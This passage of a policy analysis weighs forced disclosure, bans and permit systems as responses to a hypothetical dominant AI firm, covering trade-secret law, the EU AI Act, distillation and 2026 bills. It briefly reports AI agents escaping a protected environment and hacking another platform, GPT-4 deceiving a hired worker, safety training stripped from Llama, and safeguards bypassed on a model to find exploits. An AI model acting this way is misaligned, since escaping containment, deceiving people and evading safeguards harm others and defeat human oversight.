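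The Court also held that a taking under the law would be for public use even if competitors benefited most, because Congress wanted to avoid duplicated research and get products to consumers sooner. It said the trial judge should not have blocked the law, since Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward. So the Constitution probably allows Congress to give the leader's model to its rivals, but the government may have to pay for it. For a company with a long lead, compensation could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

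A state that offers no compensation takes a bigger legal risk. Musser found only one case, *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a court struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets. The Massachusetts statute required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge thought publication completely destroyed the companies' property in those secrets. Another applied the looser test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case, and that test weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

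Musser suggests that lawmakers set up arbitration to value the secrets, and that they avoid promising secrecy to companies that apply for permits. He also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. A president who feared the leading company might try to argue that this exception applies.

UberTool would be a difficult case because it hasn't applied for a permit, so the government couldn't say that the company had accepted disclosure in exchange for one. The government might argue that the right to sell accounting services is itself a benefit, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2015, in a case about a program that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit and that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A judge would have to decide whether advanced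 AI is dangerous enough to be treated like a pesticide.

Elon Musk's company xAI is now testing in court how far this protection goes. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. xAI sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

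Hattingh (2026) doubted that xAI's trade secrets claim would succeed, in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block California's law because xAI hadn't shown that it threatened any trade secret. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later. A win for California would show that states can require summaries, but it would be little guide to whether they can require companies to disclose weights, which are much closer to the specific, valuable details that courts protect.

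### Trade agreements on source code

Several trade agreements limit what governments can demand from foreign software companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in effect since 2020, bars each country from requiring another member's company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using its software. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation or case if they guard against unauthorized disclosure. A 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan has a similar rule. The EU's 2020 agreement with Britain also lets courts and competition authorities require access to remedy harm to competition.

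These rules would do little to protect an American company that led in AI. They protect foreign software, so Congress could still pass a disclosure law for American companies. The United States and the EU have no agreement that contains such rules. The rules don't mention weights, and a government could argue that weights are not source code because nobody writes them. No trade panel has decided that question. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting such rules in World Trade Organization talks, to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies.

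### The EU's right to look inside

The EU's AI Act lets regulators inspect AI models. Its duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the new powers.

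The Commission's AI Office usually starts by asking for information. *Article 92* of the act, published by the European Commission, allows the office to evaluate a model itself, either because the answers are insufficient or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The office must first consult a board of member states. The Commission may then request access to the model, including its source code, but must give its reasons and a deadline.

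Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, this access can include source code, weights, the computers that host the model and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

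The inspectors may not pass any of this on to rivals. *Article 78*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the act, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts who help with an evaluation must keep the same secrets.

National authorities have a narrower power over "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Under *Article 74*, they can see source code only if they need it to check compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for some of these systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, so authorities will have little use for this power before those dates.

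Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That many people may be enough to test a few models, but a company with thousands of engineers could produce evidence faster than they could read it.

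The act might also not cover UberTool in its early years. Under Recital 97 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the definition of a general-purpose model should not include models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The recital also exempts some purely internal uses, though the most capable models should always have to meet the relevant duties. UberTool would find it much harder to claim an exemption once it used its model to sell accounting services in the EU. By then it might also prefer a fine of 3% of its revenue to letting inspectors in, although the Commission could respond by restricting the model.

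### What the law already makes public

No law in the United States or the EU requires an AI company to give its model's weights or source code to rivals or the public. The EU and California both require developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the EU also requires them to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but Hattingh notes that both exempt trade secrets. Lawfare warned that earlier drafts of state bills would have let developers withhold anything they considered a trade secret, without anyone checking.

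A bill in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, would require companies to publish information about how they train and test large models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Like the state laws, it would let companies keep the models themselves.

### Spreading power and arming attackers

The main argument for publishing the leading company's weights is that it would spread power. The main argument against it is that it would arm attackers and that nobody could undo it. Voluntary releases of weights by other companies provide some evidence for both arguments.

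R1 shows how quickly a published model can spread. DeepSeek released the weights in January 2025, and within ten days Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model to their cloud customers. Perplexity, an AI search company, soon released a version retrained to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek withheld its training data and much of its training code, which made the training harder to repeat but didn't stop anyone from using or adapting the model. The AI company Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing parts. Publication ended DeepSeek's control over R1, but cloud companies with many chips were best placed to profit from the model.

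Published weights also make it easy to remove safeguards. In 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes on a single chip. License terms do little to prevent misuse. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had built an intelligence tool on an older Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized but could not take the model back.

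In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It compared the risk with what people could already do using closed models, search engines and other tools. Its conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but later models can do much more.

Voluntary releases are also a poor guide to a forced one. Open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed models, so defenders have had better tools than attackers who relied on open weights. An order to publish the leader's best model would immediately remove that advantage. A court could delay publication for a year to give defenders time to fix weaknesses, but the leader would also have another year to extend its lead. Disclosure only to licensed rivals would give fewer attackers access to the model, if the rivals could prevent leaks.

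### Copying a model from its answers

Rivals can also get part of a model's ability without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. The new model can be smaller and much cheaper to build. Musser cites this as one reason even limited disclosure can seriously harm an AI company.

In March 2023 Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, and trained a small LLaMA model on them. The project cost less than $600, and the trained model seemed to follow instructions about as well as OpenAI's. But Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found later that year that such imitations mostly copied ChatGPT's style. People rated their answers highly, but in tests they improved little on tasks that the copied answers didn't cover.

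In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into an open model with 32 billion weights, using about 800,000 examples. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics exam, against 79.8% for R1. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by letting it practice on problems without R1's answers, scored only 47%. The exam had 30 questions, and DeepSeek could use R1's full written reasoning, which many companies now hide from their customers. Still, the result suggests that a rival with a decent model and good examples can copy a valuable skill.

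In February 2026 Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

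In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November), one American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the Chinese companies had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These companies also have skilled researchers and publish their own methods, so outsiders can't easily separate the causes.

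If distillation works this well, an order to sell rivals access to a model would also force the company to disclose part of the model's ability. The company could limit the number of questions, hide the model's reasoning or ban copying in its terms, and a court would have to decide which limits were fair. UberTool sells no access, so its rivals couldn't distill its model without such an order.

The accusations also make public release less likely, because a government that treats copying a model's answers as a security threat has a strong reason not to publish the model's weights.

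### Disclosing test results and computing power

Some scholars want companies to disclose facts about a model but not the model itself. Slawson proposes that AI companies report their test results and how much computing power they used in training. The proposal is meant to help antitrust officials judge why a dominant cloud company refuses to sell computing power to AI rivals.

If the company keeps devoting large numbers of chips to its own model after its test results have stopped improving, it may be trying to keep those chips from its rivals. If the model is still improving quickly, the company has an ordinary reason to keep the chips. Neither pattern proves intent, but officials could use these patterns to decide when to request internal documents. Slawson would not require companies to reveal their algorithms, and the government could keep the reports confidential.

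Such reports could also help officials notice a company that is hiding its lead. But the law would have to cover models that the company uses only internally and require regular reports between releases.

Someone would also have to check the reports. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines rules on training data, describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means to verify it. It uses American nutrition labels to show that verification is difficult even for food. UberTool could choose easy tests or report on an older model. An inspector could compare its reports with electricity bills and chip purchases, but would need access to the model to find out what it could do.

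## Outlawing advanced AI

Unlike disclosure, which would spread the leader's technology, a ban would keep everyone from having it. In 2026, two bills in Congress proposed bans and a lawsuit in California sought one. The three differ in what they would forbid and for how long.

### What a ban can forbid

A permanent ban or a temporary moratorium can restrict either what an AI system is able to do or the inputs needed to build it, such as computing power and data centers. People fear the system's abilities, but nobody can measure them until it exists. Officials can count chips and data centers in advance, though these counts only roughly predict what a model will be able to do.

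| Proposal | What it would forbid | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill, ban | Systems above a level of ability | Never |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Work on systems that take a very large amount of computing to train | When a new department has staff and rules |
| Data center bill | Building or upgrading AI data centers | When a later law expressly ends it |
| Future of Life Institute statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |

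### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced this bill on September 3, 2026, and released its text on September 23.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first covers any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily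 modify to do so.

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter, a kind of permit, from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before a public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

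This pause could be long. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but the bureau took a year to open and then had to write its main rules. A president who disliked the new AI department could also understaff it, which would prolong the pause, or approve weak rules, which would end the pause early.

The department would monitor the most capable systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", so it would need access to a company's models long before release. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news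 site.

Abroad, the United States would seek agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to stop others from building it. These efforts would start with little support. According to Forkast, all the G20 members endorsed principles on September 1 and 2 that advise against creating new regulators just for AI.

The bill would be much easier to apply to UberTool than competition law. Because the bill covers development as well as sale, the company could not avoid it by keeping its tools in-house. The department would still have to find out what UberTool had built.

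### Would it ban models already on sale?

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The permanent ban could cover some current models, depending on which people's performance is used as the human standard.

Suppose officials list 100 kinds of mental work and test a model on each. The model beats the average adult at 85, the average professional at 40 and the best experts at 10. If the average adult is the standard, the model beats humans at most tasks, so the bill bans it. If the average professional is the standard, the final text allows it, but the September 3 summary might not, since 40 kinds of work could count as a broad range.

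These numbers are invented, but the best models on sale do beat the average adult at programming, mathematics, translation and many other kinds of written work. People still do better at some visual tasks and many long projects. OpenAI's president said that Astra, a model the company released on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A system at that level would come close to the summary's "match or exceed" standard, so prosecutors might be able to use a company's own advertising as evidence against it.

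The second definition is hard to test, because nobody can safely let a model try to overthrow a government. Casar has also described superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*). That comes closest to what he fears, but it describes a failure of control rather than an ability, so whether a model meets the definition might depend on which company runs it.

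The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, this list could cover models from years ago. During testing in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 deceived a worker it had hired online by claiming to be a person with poor eyesight. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The department would have to decide what level of each ability triggers the ban.

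The computing threshold is much clearer, but training computation is a poor measure of a model's capability. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights the model uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 used only 37 billion of its weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a third of the threshold, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 legally during the pause. GPT-4, an older and generally weaker model, took about twice the threshold by outside estimates.

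Vague definitions matter more since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) argues that Congress therefore has to get its definitions right in the text of the law. This slightly overstates the point, because Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. Otherwise, judges will decide what superintelligence means in individual lawsuits.

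Lawmakers could instead ban specific features, but companies can design around such a ban. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 named certain guns and prohibited others that combined several features, such as a bayonet mount and a folding stock. Manufacturers removed a feature or two and kept selling very similar guns.

### Support, opposition and prospects

Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself. Scholz said the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity."

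The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". The think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" that would slow medicine and research and keep costs high for families. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

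In November the Democrats won back control of Congress, which improves the chances of some AI law. But the bill will expire with the old Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would then need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Not all Democrats support a ban, and milder bills will compete with it. A ban before 2029 therefore looks unlikely unless a disaster changes many minds. The sponsors seem to be planning for 2029 too, since progressives reportedly want potential Democratic presidential candidates to adopt the idea (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

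The bill's stated motives are the danger of advanced AI and the power of the people building it. Its announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". But most of the announcement's evidence and most of the bill's provisions concern loss of control. No provision would break up a leading company or share its profits. Sanders addressed those aims in a separate bill in June, which would tax the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public fund.

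### The data center moratorium

In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers. Sanders' bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), defines a data center by a power threshold of 20 megawatts combined with other tests. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack laws protecting workers and humanity from AI, so companies could not simply build there instead.

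The moratorium would end only when Congress passes an AI safety law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A divided Congress normally favors AI companies because it passes no restrictions, but under this bill it would leave the restrictions in place, so the companies would have to lobby for a safety law.

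The bill would do less against a company that was already far ahead. UberTool could keep using its existing data centers and look for ways to get more from each chip, while rivals with fewer data centers could not build the ones they needed to catch up.

### The lawsuit to halt development

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want an injunction ordering the companies to stop developing and deploying new frontier models. Seven weeks earlier, the Alliance had judged the Sanders-Casar ban too strong.

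The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked into another company's platform. OpenAI noticed days later. The complaint lists other incidents, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government health database. It also cites the companies' own warnings about their technology against them.

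California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it protects the public as well as competitors. The complaint lists five allegedly unlawful practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They include the development of general AI or superintelligence, and "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems improving AI systems), which is UberTool's whole plan.

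The nonprofits face several obstacles. No California statute expressly outlaws building superintelligence, so they have to show that the work breaks some more general law, or that its harm outweighs its benefits. Private plaintiffs must also have lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023, when it ruled that staff time an organization spends fighting the practice can count as such a loss. Finally, California judges may decline a case under this law if it would make them settle complex economic policy that belongs to the legislature, as a case seeking to halt frontier AI likely would.

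An older case suggests that judges may be more willing to delay one risky AI project than to stop a field of research, which would give opponents a partial win. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California from spraying genetically modified bacteria on a potato field because officials had not properly studied the environmental risk. He also stopped the government from approving similar experiments. An appeals court upheld the first order but lifted the second, and researchers ran the field test in 1987.

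### The case for a ban, and four objections

Supporters of a ban need five premises:

1. Companies may soon be able to build superintelligence.
2. Nobody knows how to keep it under control.
3. A failure could be impossible to undo.
4. The companies will not stop on their own.
5. A law can stop them at an acceptable cost.

AI companies make the first claim themselves. The July incident supports the second, although those agents were far from superintelligent and OpenAI regained control. The third is the most disputed because it concerns a system that nobody has built.

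Good evidence supports the fourth. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Each company therefore waits for the others, and companies that try to agree to slow down together risk an antitrust suit like the one Huamani described.

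Most objections concern the fifth premise. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued about it on the podcast *Doom Debates* in November 2025.

#### Nobody can define superintelligence

Ball doubted that a law could define superintelligence without also covering useful systems. The same general abilities that make a model dangerous also help it design medicines.

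Tegmark answered that the law doesn't need a perfect definition. Drug companies must show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it, so no statute has to list every dangerous molecule. AI companies could bear the same burden of proof. This addresses the vague wording, but the regulator still has to decide how much proof is enough. If some companies can meet the standard, the rule is a permit system, which many people who reject a ban would accept.

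#### Foreign developers would continue

Trump and many others warn that a ban on advanced AI would let China take the lead. An example with invented numbers shows when this would make a ban a mistake.

Suppose a safe arrival of superintelligence is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and building it now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Going ahead is then worth 0.80 on average. Suppose also that a successful ban gives researchers time to cut the risk to 5%, but the delay reduces the benefits by 5%. The ban is then worth 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If a foreign developer goes ahead despite the ban, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, the result is worth 0.70. On these assumptions, the ban is the better choice as long as the chance of a foreign developer going ahead is below about 51%.

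If Americans value a foreign success only half as much as their own, the foreign case is worth 0.35 to them, and the ban is better only if the chance is below about 19%. If building it now carried only a 1% risk, the ban would be the worse choice even if every country obeyed. When people disagree about a ban, their disagreement may therefore be about the danger rather than about China. Tegmark thought a catastrophe likely without regulation, while Ball thought it very unlikely.

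Tegmark also argued that China's rulers would not want a system that could take power from them. This gives them a reason to ban it at home, but only if they believe it would escape their control. Casar compares the task with Cold War arms agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit V3 would have broken, and monitor those above 10²². It would also keep large groups of chips in places that inspectors can watch.

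A long American lead makes a temporary pause less risky. If the best foreign developer is two years behind, American companies could stop development for one year and still be ahead. A permanent ban would require a treaty, because without one foreign developers could eventually overtake any lead.

#### The benefits would be lost

ITIF's objection is strongest against the pause, because many useful models exceed 10²⁵ operations and the pause would delay their improved successors. Casar replies that he too is excited about "medical breakthroughs", and Tegmark would keep developing AI tools that people can control. Companies could still find many new uses for existing models. But if the most valuable discoveries need a system that outperforms all human researchers, a permanent ban would prevent them.

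#### Enforcement would be intrusive

Ball was wary of giving a government so much control over a general technology. At first, inspectors could focus on a few dozen very large data centers, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city. Inspection would get harder as training methods improved.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²² in five years. About 26 of the chips that DeepSeek used for V3 could do that training in eight weeks. A permanent ban would therefore have to reach small companies, universities and eventually private homes, or stop people from publishing better methods. The estimate is uncertain, and AI that does research could speed up the decline.

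### Banning code and the freedom of speech

A ban on publishing AI software would face First Amendment objections. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the source code and a paper explaining it. The State Department classified the program as a weapon and told him he needed the department's permission to publish, because foreigners could read what he published.

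Bernstein sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. In 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the permission system was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline, and no duty to defend a refusal promptly in court. The court then withdrew this decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000 and those judges never ruled. The 1999 decision is therefore not binding, though another appeals court also held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

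Free-speech protection for code has limits. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but allowed the order because it targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

A ban on training superintelligence would be easier to defend against free-speech objections than a ban on publishing code. Running thousands of chips for months is conduct, and banning it would not stop anyone from writing about it. A ban on sharing model weights would fall somewhere in between, because people can share weights like a text, but nobody wrote them and a reader learns almost nothing from looking at them. A ban on publishing research papers about more efficient training would be the hardest to defend, yet a permanent ban on training superintelligence might eventually depend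 on it.

Property rights would be less of an obstacle to a ban than to forced disclosure. In 1887 the Supreme Court held that Kansas owed a brewer nothing after its ban on alcohol made his brewery nearly worthless. So a ban may cost the government far less than giving the leader's secrets to its rivals, although an order to destroy an existing model would probably bring a claim for compensation.

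### Two real prohibitions

#### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus would escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses.

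No law required anyone to obey, but there are no known violations. Few laboratories could do the work, and most of them depended on public grants and the good opinion of their colleagues. The request was narrow, so biologists had plenty of other research to do. They also had little money at stake, since Genentech, the first company founded to use the method, opened only in 1976.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

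Like the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, this moratorium was meant to last until there were rules. But the biologists relied on grants from a cautious agency, while frontier AI developers depend on investors who expect a return. The biologists also had a fairly good idea of how to contain a bacterium.

#### Supersonic flight over land, 1973

Aircraft that fly faster than sound make a loud boom on the ground. In 1964 the government tested the public's reaction by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

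This prohibition lasted more than 50 years. It was clear what it forbade, and a whole city would have heard anyone who broke it. It hurt few people, because ordinary jets were cheaper and Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, could still cross the Atlantic. Foreign airlines could not gain an advantage by ignoring it, because it applied to everyone in American airspace.

The rule limited speed, though the harm came from noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quieter supersonic airliner. Critics blamed it for decades of lost progress. Powerful opponents eventually emerged, encouraged by better designs and the hope of leading a new industry. In January 2025 a Boom Supersonic test aircraft flew faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, and in June President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the rule.

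A ban on advanced AI would lack most of the conditions that made the ban on supersonic flight last. A company can train a model secretly, a developer abroad can gain by continuing, and people would give up far more than a few hours saved on a flight. Like the supersonic speed limit, a threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOP is easy to write down, but it would apply to a large model no matter how safe the company made it.

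### One company or all of them

Congress could try to aim a ban at the leader alone. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person or company without a trial, but courts allow a law that names one company if its purpose is to prevent harm. In December 2024 an appeals court applied this reasoning to the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. Congress could also avoid naming anyone and set a threshold that only the leader had crossed.

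Rivals might support a ban on UberTool alone, since it would remove their strongest competitor and leave their own products on sale. It would also suit people who fear the leading company's power, though a breakup or price controls could achieve much the same result while keeping the technology. For people who fear the technology itself, the ban would only delay it until the next developer caught up. The November lawsuit has the same weakness, since an injunction would normally bind only the companies in the case.

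A law that applies to every company could still affect them unequally. The Sanders-Casar ban would hurt the leader most if officials decided that its best system was already superintelligent, because the company would have to destroy it. If they decided that the system fell just short, the pause would stop rivals from catching up while the leader kept using the best AI in the world.

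## Permits and government approval before release

Under a permit system, a company may train or release an advanced AI model only after the government has given permission. Nobody can get permission under a ban, and officials under a reporting duty learn about the model but cannot block it. Most American proposals fall between a reporting duty and a full permit system.

### How a permit system works

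A complete system has six steps:

1. The law sets a threshold for which models or companies need a permit. Computing power is a common measure, because a company can estimate it before training starts.
2. The company applies, describing the model, its planned uses and its safeguards.
3. Officials or outside auditors test the model. They might check whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, and whether users can get around its safeguards.
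4. Officials approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as release only to vetted customers.
5. The company can appeal to a court.
6. Officials can withdraw the permit if they discover a new danger. The company can then switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

Much of a permit system's effect depends on what happens when officials don't act. Suppose a testing office can examine ten models a year and companies submit fifteen. If every release requires approval, the backlog grows by five a year. If companies may release a model once a deadline has passed, five models a year reach the public untested.

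### What is already in force

The United States has no law requiring permits for AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, and the final order expressly rejects mandatory permits, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily work with the government on AI and cybersecurity, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

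The same month, the government forced a model off the market without a permit law. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. The Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

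California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Neither California nor New York requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

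### Five proposals in Congress

| Proposal | Who it covers | Who decides | Can officials stop a release? | What the company must provide | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer has not complied with the testing program | Code, training data and weights on request | At least $1 million a day |
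| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Mainly developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers set their own risk thresholds | It relies mainly on published plans | A public safety plan | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Commerce Department | Yes, by emergency order | Audit reports and supporting material | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order |
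| Shutdown-order bill, July 2026 | Companies and models that the federal cybersecurity agency selects | Department of Homeland Security | It can order a shutdown in an emergency | A working "kill switch" | Up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Still under negotiation | Yes, if they judge the model unsafe | Proof of reasonable precautions | No published text |

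#### S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program, according to Legisletter. Developers would have to take part and supply whatever the department asked for, including a model's weights. They could not release a covered model unless they complied.

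The bill is closer to compulsory testing than to a full permit system. It would stop a company that refuses to take part from releasing its model, but a company that cooperates could apparently release its model even if the tests went badly. A stricter system could follow, because the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan that covers permits, among other options.

The bill tells the department to develop oversight options for extreme cases, "including potential nationalization", but does not itself authorize a takeover. It also counts serious damage to economic competition or the labor market as an "adverse AI incident", so the testing program could cover a leading company's economic power as well as the danger of its technology.

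#### The FRONTIER Act and the draft before it

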